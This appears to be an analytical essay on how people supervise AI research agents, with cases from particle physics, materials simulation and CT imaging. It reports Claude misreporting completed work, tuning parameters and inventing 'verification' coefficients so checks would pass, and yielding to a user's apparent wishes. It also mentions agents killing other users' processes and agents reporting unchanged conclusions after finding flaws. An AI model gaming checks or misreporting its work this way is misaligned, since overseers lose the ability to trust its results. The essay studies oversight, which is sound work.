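H ⊗ J_q ⊗ J_q̄ ⊗ J_g ⊗ S

H describes how the three jets arise. Each J describes how particles spread within one jet (from the quark, the antiquark or the gluon), and S describes the low-energy "soft" radiation between the jets. The symbol ⊗ means adding up all the ways the parts can together produce a given value of C. An error in any part carries over into the final curve.

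### A problem he could judge

Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He compares it to the projects he gives second-year graduate students, which extend earlier work by established methods, so that he can check every step. He and two colleagues had already analysed the shoulders of two related measures, thrust and heavy jet mass. A 1997 paper by Catani and Webber gave the coefficient of the largest logarithm, and an old simulation program, EVENT2, could generate the spiked curve for comparison. These sources provided checks on parts of the calculation, but none contained the final result.

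He first tried a single prompt that asked for the whole paper, and every leading model failed. He then allowed himself only to send text to Claude Code, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini if he had obtained them through text prompts too.

The three models each drafted a plan, and the merged plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a file for each task and a summary for each stage, and read its previous summary before starting the next task. It needed supervision from the start. After completing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, it said it was ready for the second, and it admitted skipping half the work only after Schwartz pointed this out. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft.

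Schwartz later had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed, and had GPT and Gemini check the work. The models caught some of one another's errors. GPT solved the hardest integral, so the paper's statement that Claude performed all the calculations is not quite accurate. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few places where all of them had missed terms. None seemed able to apply a standard convention for subtracting infinities, and all three mishandled a stray log(4π).

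### Plots that were too good

By 22 December the draft looked professional and its plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. The constant 0.27 in Nguyen's project was a similar shortcut, but Nguyen's agent had reported it.

One clue was a term containing ln 3 that seemed wrong to Schwartz. When he pressed Claude about it, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". In Schwartz's finished paper, ln 3 terms come from the 120-degree geometry of the jets, and in one of the main coefficients the jet terms cancel the soft radiation terms. A physicist who expects that cancellation has reason to suspect an ln 3 term that remains.

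Claude's handling of the uncertainty band was worse. The calculation depends on several energy scales that the theorist can choose within limits, and varying them gives an estimate of how much the missing corrections could matter. Schwartz had asked for the standard variations, but Claude left out the hard-scale variation because it made the band too wide, and then altered the curve to make it smoother. By then it had stopped finding mistakes when he asked it to double-check. He writes that the plots were "too good", a judgment that depends on knowing how such plots usually look.

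The published uncertainty band includes variation in the hard scale and comes from a grid of up to 495 combinations of settings. Near the shoulder, it extends about 15 to 20 per cent on either side of the curve. The curve also has a small jump at 3/4, which the paper describes as well within the uncertainty.

### Steps that nobody had derived

The draft stated in two places that soft radiation raises C in direct proportion to its energy, without deriving this. The correct relation for a soft gluon of energy ω in a collision of total energy Q is

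δC = (3/2)(ω/Q) sin²ψ

where ψ is the angle between the gluon and the plane of the jets. A gluon in the plane has ψ = 0 and adds nothing, as it must, because a flat event cannot exceed 3/4. Schwartz thought that the setup looked wrong and asked Claude to start again from scratch. Claude then found the unsupported statements itself.

When the physicist asked Claude to confirm that its formulas agreed with the known corrections, it again made up results, writing "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. One document relied on coefficients "constructed to satisfy" a condition, which would pass a test of that condition whether or not they were right.

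The computer code had a similar fault. Claude had replaced the paper's resummation formula with a simpler one that multiplied the logarithms by a damping factor. A standard test is to switch the resummation off and check that the original logarithms return. With the simpler formula they always do, because switching it off sets the damping factor to one. Claude admitted that it had cheated only after hours of debugging.

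### What asking for a recheck achieved

Claude often wrote that it had verified something when it had not. It also tended to find one error and stop looking. But some of Schwartz's requests worked much better than others.

| What he asked for | What he got |
|---|---|
| A general search for mistakes | After a few days nothing more, though the central formula was still wrong |
| Confirmation that the formulas agreed with known corrections | Documents with invented coefficients |
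| A comparison of the draft with each task file in turn | Formulas that did not match Claude's own notes |
| A fresh calculation of the soft radiation | The unsupported statements |
| Standard cross-checks, each named by him | Bugs in the equations or the code, after about five minutes per check |

The useful requests named an operation whose result could contradict the draft. When asked only for a verdict, Claude could give one without doing the work.

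Repeating the question also has limits. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel argues on his blog, 4gravitons, that someone who rereads a text with the same knowledge will miss some mistakes every time and may start to "correct" things that were right. He is comparing language models with his classmates in a Danish course, but Schwartz saw something similar with Claude. When he pressed it for long enough on a hard point, it gave the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified. An admission of error under questioning is therefore also weak evidence unless a calculation accompanies it. Schwartz added a standing instruction that Claude should either show a calculation or admit that it did not know, and he reports that such written instructions help a little but not enough.

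### The wrong central formula

The most serious error was at the beginning of the paper, in the factorization formula. Claude had carried part of it over from a different physical system without modifying it. Schwartz does not name that system in his essay, but the likely source is the formula for thrust or heavy jet mass, whose jet functions depend only on a jet's total mass. For the C-parameter, direction matters as well. If a jet splits in two, its contribution is

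c = 12 sin²φ · m²/Q²

where c is the distance above the shoulder, rescaled as (8/3)(C − 3/4), m is the mass of the jet, and φ is the angle between the plane of the splitting and the plane of the event. A jet that splits within the event plane contributes nothing, and a jet of the same mass that splits at right angles to it contributes the maximum. A function that knows only the mass cannot tell them apart.

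Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he then needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. He corrected it in two sentences, telling Claude that its "collinear sector", the part describing the jets, was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so, and repaired the formula and the results that depended on it. Claude had missed the error in every earlier recheck, which Schwartz explains by saying it had convinced itself that the formula was correct. His own work on the related measures presumably helped him see which part could not be reused.

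### Few corrections, many hours

The appendix to Schwartz's essay suggests closer supervision than that message does. It lists 270 sessions, 51,248 messages and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. The message count is a poor measure of his effort. It averages about 15 a minute over those hours, so most of the messages must have been something other than prompts he typed, presumably Claude's tool calls and their results. The hours are a better measure, and they amount to about four a day for two weeks, or 11 to 13 minutes per session.

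Schwartz does not say how much of this time went to reading physics and how much to moving labels on plots, which also took many prompts. But the corrections depended on the reading, because he did not know in advance that the jet functions were at fault and also had to read the parts that were right. A log of his interventions would include the two sentences but not the hours behind them. Duraisamy (2026), who was not involved in the project, stresses that Schwartz sat with the model and directed it rather than building an autonomous pipeline. Anthropic (2026) also describes the work as done "under close human supervision".

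So only the decisive corrections were sparse, not the supervision that produced them. This matters for anyone who hopes to supervise many agents at once, because their reading time is limited even if good corrections are short.

Mistakes remained in the text even after this much reading. The version of Schwartz's paper dated 7 January 2026 derives the effect of a jet splitting in two. It argues that only the part of the splitting within the event plane contributes, then concludes that splittings within the plane contribute nothing. The conclusion is right, because a flat event cannot exceed 3/4, but the argument printed for it is wrong. Schwartz had spent much of the two weeks removing faults of this kind.

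### Would a less expert supervisor have published the error?

A supervisor who did not check the work could quite possibly have been misled, because after three days they would have had a complete draft, good-looking plots and an agent that declared the work correct. Schwartz says he would also have had to check everything in a first project with a student. He concedes, though, that no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. Claude's speed and polish gave him none of the warning that an adviser gets from a slow or hesitant student.

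A checklist might replace some of the expertise. One standard test checks that the final answer does not depend on the energy scale at which a theorist separates H, the Js and S, since that scale is arbitrary. A jet function borrowed from another measure would probably fail this test if the other parts had been calculated independently. But Claude tended to choose coefficients to satisfy conditions, which could make the test meaningless. The supervisor would need to know the test and be able to tell whether the agent had chosen coefficients to pass it.

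If supervision requires expertise, people need a way to acquire it, and Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, points out that university research also exists to educate people. Von Hippel argues on 4gravitons that the main product of a student project is a trained physicist, and that prompting a model teaches the necessary care less well than doing the calculation. Because students spend much of their time learning, Schwartz's comparison of two weeks with one or two years is also less straightforward. His estimate for working alone is a fairer baseline and gives a speed-up of roughly six to eleven times. His estimates for a student and for working alone are both guesses, since nobody did the same calculation without Claude.

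### One expert's account on the model maker's site

Natelson calls Schwartz "not exactly unbiased" and notes that he ends the essay by recommending a $20 subscription. An anonymous reader of Natelson's blog asks how many problems Schwartz tried before he found one that worked. Schwartz mentions only this one in the essay, though he says that most of his later attempts at ambitious problems fail. Natelson also reports that a colleague found such tools much less effective on little-explored problems in higher dimensions. Schwartz's bias does not obviously extend to his account of the errors, since someone promoting the tool would have little reason to dwell on faked plots. The essay is a better source on the ways supervision was necessary than on the time saved.

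Opus 4.5 is also an old model now, and later reports describe models working with less human guidance. In a result from early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a simple formula for a class of gluon collisions, and another version of the model proved it after about 12 hours. Anthropic calls this a step beyond Schwartz's project because the human authors had not found the formula. Von Hippel compares the work to a several-month project by an unusually bright student. He adds on 4gravitons that the paper includes no prompts or outputs, so readers cannot tell how much the humans contributed.

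Von Hippel had said he would be impressed by the nine-loop version of a particular scattering calculation, where each "loop" is a further level of precision. Anthropic's Claude Science then completed it for about $1,000 without much guidance. Von Hippel doubts that this would have been possible six months earlier. Anthropic paid him to write about the result, and he has not seen the logs. He says the task suited an agent because earlier papers had set out a clear procedure and the answer was particularly easy to verify. Schwartz's calculation also had an established procedure, but one part of it did not apply to the new problem, and Claude did not notice this until Schwartz pointed it out. The nine-loop result shows that an agent can now follow a long procedure with little help, but it does not show that the agent would notice when the procedure no longer applies.

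Schwartz says the models lack taste, the sense of which research directions are worth pursuing. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, reports a similar view from Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after Schwartz at a physics conference in March 2026. Ginsberg, speaking for himself, said that asking good questions remains a human task and that AI cannot give an answer outside the consensus. That last claim already looks doubtful. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased Claude model improved a long-standing bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a new idea and that the result seemed to provide one.

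Schwartz used his taste when he chose the problem, before Claude began. The errors he caught afterwards were in derivations and plots, and he found them because he knew the subject and was willing to reread the whole draft, so taste does not explain his corrections very well either.

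## Sixteen human interventions in a materials simulation campaign

Schwartz read the drafts himself and found the most serious errors. In a campaign on copper-zinc surfaces that Fei and colleagues reported in November 2026, a second agent did much of the checking and found the flaw in the most prominent claim. The campaign ran on MatHarness, a system that assigns research roles to several language models, among them Claude Opus 4.8. Over about two weeks, the agents made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times, an average of once per 855 calls.

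### The question and the calculations

Methanol plants use catalysts that contain copper and zinc oxide, and chemists still debate where the zinc sits while the reaction runs. Molecules that stick to the surface can pull zinc atoms up to it or push them below it. The agents had to find out which molecules have which effect, on which kinds of surface, and why, and they received no procedure. They mostly studied a simplified model, single zinc atoms in solid copper. This model contains no zinc oxide, so the results apply only indirectly to a working catalyst.

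For each case the agents calculated a segregation energy:

E_seg = E(zinc at the surface) − E(zinc inside)

A negative value means that zinc prefers the surface. On clean copper the values lie between −0.24 and −0.30 electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy suited to single atoms. The agents then attached molecules and calculated the shift:

ΔΔE_seg = E_seg(with molecules) − E_seg(clean)

On a stepped copper surface, for instance, the fragment HCO shifts the energy by +0.40 eV. On the clean surface, the energy is −0.30 eV, so the total becomes +0.10 eV and the zinc atom is more stable in the interior. The shift also depends on coverage, roughly the share of surface sites that molecules occupy.

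Each energy comes from density-functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical treatment of the electrons. The program calculates the forces on the atoms, moves the atoms slightly and repeats this until the forces almost vanish. The campaign's 191 DFT runs, including tests and restarts, took about 970 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), or about five per run.

To decide where to spend this time, the agents first made 171 evaluations with a machine-learning model that approximates DFT using a small fraction of the computation. The model predicted small effects in both directions, but in 14 of the 17 DFT comparisons that passed later checks, the molecules drove zinc below the surface.

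### Where people intervened

Fei and colleagues sort the interventions by kind.

| Kind | Number | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | Set the research objective |
| Technical correction | 3 | Matched calculations to hardware by size; stopped agents from killing other users' processes; fixed a restart fault |
| Method constraint | 1 | Set a threshold for suspiciously large energy shifts |
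| Change of goal | 2 | Added the shape of the surface to the thesis; split the results into two papers |
| Approval | 9 | Agreed to a step at a decision fork |

The restart fault shows how much a small correction can save. An earlier process had died while writing a file, leaving it incomplete. Each restarted calculation quit when it tried to read past the end of the file, and the scheduler started it again. The graphics processor looked busy, but the calculation never advanced. Discarding the damaged file and keeping the rest of the saved state fixed the problem.

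It is less clear who found the cause. The tally lists the fix as a human intervention, and the paper refers to a "one-time human diagnosis", but the same passage credits MatHarness with tracing the fault. Human diagnosis would not be unusual, judging by *Atria Dawn*, for which participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each task. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76 per cent moved forward through human intervention and 23 per cent through the agent alone. People mostly supplied context, diagnosed the problem or changed the method, and they took over the work in under 1 per cent of cases.

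The first change of goal has the same attribution problem. Fei and colleagues count it as human steering, but elsewhere they write that MatHarness modified the goal in response to its own data. The second change did not last. The system drafted two manuscripts, one with copper as the main metal and one with zinc, and either a person or the system later merged them. The tally does not include the merger, and the merged manuscript still cites a "companion study" that is now part of the same manuscript.

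The nine approvals fall into the phases of research as follows.

| Phase | What a person approved |
|---|---|
| Question and design | One proposal from a discussion among several models, with its experiment plan |
| Design | The auditor agent's rule that calculations on all surfaces must use the same sampling density |
| Design | A DFT budget for the queue that the screening model had ranked |
| Design | Extra runs to compare the screening model with DFT |
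| Design | Use of the screening model only to order the queue |
| Execution | Results from calculations that missed the strict stopping criterion |
| Execution | An extension to single copper atoms in zinc |
| Analysis | A transfer of computing time to a disputed result about the molecule formate |
| Claims | The revised claims after an audit |

Five of the nine concern the question or the design, and none concerns the writing. Schwartz's most important corrections came after the first complete draft, whereas people in the copper-zinc campaign decided more in advance and left more of the later checking to the auditor agent.

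### What an approval involved

More than half of the 16 interventions were approvals, so the meaning of the total depends on how much thought went into them. In two of them a person made a real choice, once by picking one proposal from several and once by moving computing time from a low-priority calculation to a more urgent one. Others mostly ratified what the agents had already established. For example, DFT had already contradicted the screening model by the time someone agreed to demote it.

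Fei and colleagues do not show how often a human refused a proposal or sent one back. If people accepted everything, the proposals may have been good, or the approvals may have been a formality. A log of refusals and of what the reviewer opened before deciding would help. Researchers would have to vary the placement of the gates in an experiment to find out which ones mattered.

At least one human approval affected more than half of the main calculations. Of the 50, 21 ran until the forces fell below the strict limit. In the other 29 the energy had levelled off, and a person agreed to accept them as "best-effort" results. That may be reasonable, because a flat energy often means that moving the atoms further would change little. But many of the shifts under study are only a tenth or two of an electronvolt, and the manuscript calls its results "converged DFT" without mentioning the exception.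 The phrase may refer to other numerical settings, but few readers would interpret it that way.

The system's design also kept the count low. The main agent's instructions stated that no human was available during a task and that it should not ask for permission. Emami and colleagues had likewise found that the number of questions depends heavily on the instructions. The count also includes no minor reminders, like the note about a page limit that *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* counted as a steering event, either because nobody gave any in two weeks or because nobody counted them.

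The 16 interventions don't include all the human work. Experts helped distil the written procedures that the campaign started with, and human specialists checked the core claims of the finished manuscript, though that check may already be counted as the last of the nine approvals. The count also leaves out how much time people spent. The ratio of one intervention to 855 tool calls is therefore hard to interpret, especially as about 8,600 of the calls were terminal commands. People intervened once for every 12 DFT runs.

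### The formate claim

The central claim of the agents' draft was that formate (HCOO), a fragment that forms when carbon dioxide picks up a hydrogen atom, has opposite effects on two copper surfaces. It reported that formate drew zinc up on the flat surface Cu(100), with a shift of −0.43 eV, and drove zinc down on the stepped surface Cu(211), with a shift of +0.14 eV. The draft attributed the reversal to the shape of the surface.

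The auditor agent noticed that the two calculations also differed in coverage, which was 0.19 on the flat surface and 0.08 on the stepped one. Either difference could have caused the reversal. The system set up further calculations at lower coverages by removing molecules from the existing models, and a person approved the computing time.

| Surface | Coverage | Shift (eV) | Effect on zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
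| Flat, Cu(100) | 0.06 | −0.65 | Draws it up |
| Flat, Cu(100) | 0.13 | −0.11 | Draws it up |
| Flat, Cu(100) | 0.19 | −0.43 | Draws it up |
| Stepped, Cu(211) | 0.04 | −0.12 | Draws it up |
| Stepped, Cu(211) | 0.08 | +0.14 | Drives it down |

At low coverage, formate draws zinc up on both surfaces, so a step alone does not reverse the effect. Fei and colleagues conclude that the shape of the surface sets the coverage at which the effect reverses. A person approved withdrawing the original claim.

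They call the original claim "refuted", which is a little too strong. The low coverages being compared, 0.06 and 0.04, match only roughly. The stepped surface has a positive shift at 0.08, while the flat surface has negative shifts at 0.06 and 0.13. Unless the flat surface behaves oddly between those two coverages, the shifts on the two surfaces still have opposite signs at 0.08. The original claim, though wrong as a general statement, was probably right at that coverage.

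The manuscript also included only part of the correction. The writing agent left out the value of −0.12 eV, which had overturned the claim. It called for calculations at matched low coverages, which had already been run. It also inferred from the three values on the flat surface that the sign depends on coverage there, although all three are negative. Fei and colleagues warn that minor oversights may remain in the text, but these errors concern the campaign's best-known result, and they evidently remained after human sign-off on the claims.

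### What the auditor's catch implies

In the formate episode, an agent detected that the explanation was wrong even though the numbers had passed the tests. Nguyen's claim that only the physicist can detect a wrong explanation behind correct numbers therefore does not hold as a general rule.

But the two cases required different knowledge. Nguyen had to know how galaxy flows blur a pattern to propose the redesign. The auditor only had to notice that two things had changed at once, which is a fault in any experiment. It had caught a similar fault earlier, when the agents compared surface energies calculated with different sampling densities. The agents repeated those calculations with a uniform density, and the ranking of the surfaces did not change. Both catches concern unfair comparisons, so they don't suggest that the auditor would have noticed a formula carried over from the wrong physical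 system, as Schwartz did.

People may even have contributed to the formate error. The first change of goal made surface shape central to the thesis, partly because formate seemed to reverse between surfaces. If a human made that change, as listed in the tally, they gave more weight to a comparison that the auditor later found to be faulty.

The main agent may already have had this doubt. An intermediate snapshot of the project record lists, among its open questions, whether surface shape or coverage drives formate's effect. If the snapshot predates the audit, the agent wrote down the question and still drafted the claim. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found this pattern in 82.5 per cent of 800 research runs without human intervention, where the agent identified a critical problem but reported its conclusion unchanged. The percentage is somewhat uncertain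 because another agent labelled the runs and the researchers consider this group of failures harder to judge. They propose that a system could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. An auditor who can demand a new calculation plays a similar role.

All nine MatHarness authors also worked on that study, where they list their affiliation as Prentis AI, the company that publishes the MatHarness code. Their senior author, Ritankar Das, founded Titan Holdings, which by its own account builds and operates AI companies. The authors have an interest in showing both that unaided agents fail and that their system helps.

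The controlled test of the system is weak because the baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, could not run calculations. The system correctly judged all eight materials cases, four of which had planted flaws. The baseline accepted none of the four sound cases and caught two of the four flawed ones. An ordinary coding agent with the same scientific software would have been a fairer comparison. The copper-zinc campaign has no comparison, since Fei and colleagues never repeated it without the auditor or without the human approvals. They also estimate that a senior doctoral student would have needed one to two months, but this is a collaborating laboratory's guess.

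### A human rule that removed eight results

The threshold for large energy shifts is the best example of a human judgment that the agents then applied on their own. A segregation energy is meaningful only if the two calculations are identical except for the position of the zinc atom. Strongly bound molecules sometimes rearranged the surface differently in the two calculations, so the energy difference reflected the rearrangement as well as the zinc atom's position. A person therefore specified that a shift of more than 0.5 eV in either direction should count as a warning of such a rearrangement.

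The auditor applied this rule and removed eight of 25 comparisons. The main result is that molecules drove zinc below the surface in 14 of the remaining 17. If the eight had been kept, the count could have been anywhere from 14 to 22 of 25, depending on their signs. The rule, which came from a human, therefore affected the main numerical result at least as much as the formate correction did.

The threshold is a crude rule, however. The manuscript describes the eight cases as real rearrangements of the surface, not numerical errors, so they were unsuitable only as measures of segregation. One of the formate values, −0.65 eV, exceeds the threshold but still appears as evidence. The manuscript suggests this may be because a large shift only triggers an inspection, and the comparison stays if both surfaces kept the same structure. Elsewhere, though, it describes the threshold as a plain cut-off.

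### Turning corrections into instructions

MatHarness stores such rules as reusable instructions, often called skills, which an agent loads when it needs them. The paper counts one-time fixes (H_cap) separately from recurring oversight (H_run). The three technical corrections and the threshold give H_cap = 4, and the objective, the two changes of goal and the nine approvals give H_run = 12.

If the four stored fixes work perfectly and later campaigns need no new ones, the average over n campaigns is 12 + 4/n interventions. That is 16 for one campaign and 13 for four, and it never falls below 12, so the fixes remove at most a quarter of the interventions. They could remove a larger share of the human effort, since diagnosing a restart fault may take longer than approving a budget.

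The line between one-time fixes and lasting rules is partly a matter of judgment. Three of the approvals also set lasting rules on sampling density, use of the screening model and acceptance of calculations that had levelled off. If these three count as one-time fixes, the split becomes 7 and 9.

The developers still need a second campaign to test their forecast that H_cap will shrink. A project on a different material might reuse all four fixes and still need four new ones. *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence from a laboratory robot that learned two tasks in succession. Human teaching time fell from 360 minutes on the first task to 114 on the second, and the robot's requests for teaching fell from 26 to nine. Of the 24 skills the second task required, the robot reused 17 unchanged, revised two and learned five from scratch.

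People saved time on the second task almost entirely because it overlapped with the first. They spent 18 minutes per skill that the robot lacked on the first task and about 16 minutes per skill that it had to learn or revise on the second, so teaching each skill took only slightly less time. Both tasks involved the same plates, tubes and pipettes, and people would have saved less time on a task with less in common. The robot learned partly from physical demonstrations, so the figures may not apply to written instructions.

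MatHarness offers a smaller piece of evidence on written lessons. When Fei and colleagues gave a lighter model a record of past failures, it caught 15 of 16 planted flaws instead of 10. This suggests that stored lessons help an agent find errors, but the test did not measure whether people had to intervene less often. *Wink* (2026) did measure this for a related technique, a system that detects when a coding agent goes astray and corrects it automatically. In a live industrial comparison, the system reduced engineers' interventions per session by 4.2 per cent.

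The value of an instruction also depends on who writes it. In *SkillsBench* (2026), human-curated instructions raised agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points. When an agent wrote the instructions and a fresh session used them, success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no instructions. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which tests a system built to create and manage its own skills, self-written instructions did help, though less than human ones. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites a four-round experiment on repeated revision in which accuracy rose at first and then fell.

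The copper-zinc fixes lie between these cases if a person found the problem and an agent wrote the rule. Some machine-learning projects go further and let a language-model supervisor patch the instructions. In either arrangement, a rule can remain in use after the conditions that justified it no longer hold. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents sometimes retrieve the wrong instruction, use one in the wrong context or follow one too rigidly. The 0.5 eV threshold could fail in this way in an alloy where molecules shift the energies more strongly. An agent that applied it as a plain cut-off would discard sound results, and a person would have to notice and change the rule.

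## Physics and imaging projects that divided supervision by stage

Five of the nine human approvals in the copper-zinc campaign concerned the question or the design. Four other projects from 2026 also recorded what people and agents did at each stage: two in particle physics, one in medical imaging and one at an X-ray source. From their records, supervision appears to have been most demanding where the agents had no trusted answer to check their results against, but none of the projects measured how much time people spent supervising.

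### A collider study with a fixed division of labour

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, had an agent repeat a published simulation study for a proposed electron–positron collider. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex for the research, and Anthropic's Claude only for editing and checking the manuscript. In the simulated collisions, a Higgs boson decays through two Z bosons into four muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The muons' directions show how strongly the two Z bosons are correlated, and a single number, I₃, summarizes this correlation. If I₃ exceeds 2, the correlation cannot be explained by any theory in which each boson has fixed properties and cannot influence the other.

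To calculate I₃, the agent had to connect programs that generate the collisions, add radiation, simulate the detector and select events. Gao and colleagues described the division of work as follows.

| Stage | Agent's task | Human intervention | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial audit | Read the source material, reconstruct the method, list ambiguities | Set the objective, the material, the permitted tools and the rules of the comparison | Prevent premature coding, silent assumptions and tuning |
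| Theory | Write the formulas as code and test their consistency | Require checks from first principles; reject arbitrary rescaling | Establish I₃ before simulating the detector |
| Production | Build and test the simulation chain | Authorise production runs and major changes | Keep control of the official version |
| Anomalies and mechanisms | Propose and run tests of possible explanations | Approve the frozen definitions; judge whether the tests make physical sense | Prevent changes after seeing results; keep interpretation with people |
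| Manuscript | Organise results, draft text, check consistency | Select the claims, revise the interpretation, approve the text | Keep the authors responsible |

At first the agent was allowed only to read and take notes. It had to trace each physics choice to the source material where possible, write down whatever the original paper left unspecified, and stop before installing software or running simulations. People then authorised the theory code, the small tests and the full production in turn. The table covers only major interventions, so it gives no total to compare with the 16 in the copper-zinc campaign. It also doesn't show how often anyone refused a request.

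### Why the definitions came before the results

Before the team looked at the full sample of 200,000 simulated collisions, it froze the definition of I₃, the selection rules, the order of the detector stages and the method for estimating uncertainties. After that, the agent could change them only with explicit human permission. An analysis usually has many reasonable versions, and researchers who have already seen the results can drift toward the version with the most striking result, perhaps without noticing.

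An early test shows how much the choice of version can matter. The analysis keeps a muon only if it is isolated, meaning that nearby particles carry little momentum. In 1,000 simulated collisions, this rule seemed to change I₃ by 0.66.

| Collisions | Definition of the events to compare | Change in I₃ due to isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Early | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | Final | 0.24 ± 0.27 |
| 200,000 | Final | 0.043 ± 0.019 |

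With the same 1,000 collisions, the new definition alone lowered the effect by 0.43, ten times the size of the final effect. A team free to choose a definition after seeing these numbers could have reported a large effect or almost none. The freeze was an imperfect safeguard because the team settled the final definitions after the early test, and a tenth of the full sample consists of collisions it had already used during development.

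The published values of I₃ created a related risk, because an agent could adjust the simulation's many settings until the result matched a published value such as 2.823. That match would not be evidence that the rest of the calculation was correct. Gao and colleagues therefore told their agent not to consult or use the published results while it built the analysis. They made the formal comparison after the freeze and did not retune anything afterwards.

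This protection was only an instruction. The agent had to read the original paper to reconstruct the method, and that paper contains the values of I₃. A written rule had not stopped Nguyen's agent from introducing the constant 0.27. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not blinded. Giving the agent a copy of the paper with the results removed would have been a simple improvement.

The agent's four values came within 2 per cent of the published ones, and the differences were about as large as the statistical uncertainty. This is a fairly weak test, because even the values calculated before adding radiation and detector effects were only 4 to 5 per cent below the published ones. The four values also share much of their data, since they come from successively smaller parts of the same sample. A mistake that moved I₃ by a per cent or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

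Next the agent investigated why the isolation rule changes I₃, a question with no published answer. It could read the frozen data but not alter it. It first considered the distance from each muon to the nearest jet, but its own check during the analysis showed that this distance was exactly zero for 37.5 per cent of the muons, because the "jet" contained the muon itself. It used the directions of the original quarks instead. Only 8.6 per cent of the muons closest to a quark passed the isolation rule, compared with 97 to 98 per cent of those far away.

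### Physicists decide and agents implement

*Agentic AI* (Badea, Maggi and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) reports a measurement based on real data from about 1.3 million collisions that the ALEPH detector recorded in 1994 at LEP, a former electron–positron collider. Claude Code and Codex wrote and ran all the analysis code and drafted most of the text, while the physicists made every physics decision.

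The agents measured thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision follow a single line:

T = max Σ|pᵢ · n| / Σ|pᵢ|

The pᵢ are the momenta of the particles, and n is the direction that maximizes T. T is 1 if all the particles fly along one line and ½ if they spread evenly in all directions.

The detector blurs this measurement. Only about a third of simulated events stay in the correct narrow range of T, so the agents had to estimate the original distribution from the blurred one, a step called unfolding. Unfolding applies a correction repeatedly, and too many repetitions amplify random noise, so a physicist had to approve the number of repetitions. The other approval gates covered the event selection, the method for combining uncertainties, the final figures and the interpretation.

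The physicists also checked the output at each stage. After event selection, they compared the number of remaining events with ALEPH's published numbers and inspected the particles' directions. The inspection revealed an excess in one direction, which came from one region of the detector. After unfolding, they required the corrected distribution to reproduce the raw data once the simulated blurring was added back. This check uses the same simulation as the unfolding, so if the simulation blurs events wrongly, the corrected distribution can be wrong and still pass.

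The treatment of neutral particles is an example of a physics decision. ALEPH's standard method estimated their contribution to the uncertainty by leaving many of them out and measuring how much the result changed. Badea and colleagues argue that this would exaggerate the uncertainty, because thrust without neutral particles is a different quantity. They varied the detector's response to neutral particles instead. An automatic test could not easily have settled this, because the choice depends on what the uncertainty is supposed to represent.

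It is harder to establish what the agents got wrong, because the excess at the selection stage was a detector effect and Badea and colleagues describe recurring problems rather than listing errors by stage. The physicists often left their expectations unstated, for example about how to present uncertainties, and had to clarify them over several rounds. The figures needed many small corrections, and some of the flaws affected how a reader would interpret the physics. The scripts, outputs and text also repeatedly became inconsistent with one another.

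The revised paper still seems to contain an example of this last problem. It states that the total uncertainty combines seven components, but its formula includes only six. The missing component comes from the limited number of simulated events used in the unfolding, and elsewhere the paper describes it as larger than the data's statistical uncertainty in every bin. Two passages also contradict each other about whether a standard software routine already includes this component. The plotted uncertainties may still be correct, but the discrepancy remained in the text even though the method of combining uncertainties required a physicist's approval.

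Badea and colleagues also differed from Gao and colleagues by giving the agents the known answer, ALEPH's published thrust measurement, at the start of each session. The new result agrees well with that measurement over most of the range, which they attribute to a correction for photons radiated before the collision. The correction is standard, and both earlier ALEPH analyses used it. Still, agreement with the published measurement is weaker evidence that the corrections were chosen correctly when people and agents could see it while choosing them.

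### Medical images and the cost of the base layer

*Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast between stages. Computed tomography (CT) calculates a cross-section of the body from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Claude Opus 4.8 implemented 26 methods for this calculation, called solvers, and compared them on patient scans and simulated breast images. It wrote all the code in the study, so human programming does not explain the differences in human effort between stages.

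For each solver the agent repeated a short cycle. It changed one thing, ran a job of up to 20 minutes, read a score, and kept or discarded the change. The score was

hr = max(0, 1 − E/E_FBP)

where E is the error of the solver's image and E_FBP the error of an image made by filtered back-projection, a simple standard method. A score of 0 means no improvement on the standard method, and 1 means a perfect image.

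This part needed little supervision. The agent implemented 13 of the solvers in two days and ran about 1,100 iterations in a three-week campaign. Maier and colleagues put the human work on solvers and benchmarking at a matter of hours.

Maier and colleagues report that most of the human effort in the study went into the geometry pipeline, the code that prepares the patient data for the solvers. In a patient scan, the X-ray source follows a spiral around the body, but the solvers expect measurements from a flat slice. The pipeline has to convert the spiral measurements into flat-slice measurements and produce a correctly calibrated baseline image, which took many supervised iterations.

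Part of the reason is probably that the score could not be used to check the pipeline. The score divides by the error of the baseline image, which the same pipeline produces. If a calibration fault doubled the baseline error but left a solver's image unchanged, a solver with a true score of 0.4 would appear to score 0.7, and an agent trying to raise the score would have no reason to repair the fault. A pipeline fault could also distort every solver's results, whereas a bug in one solver affects only that solver's place in the ranking.

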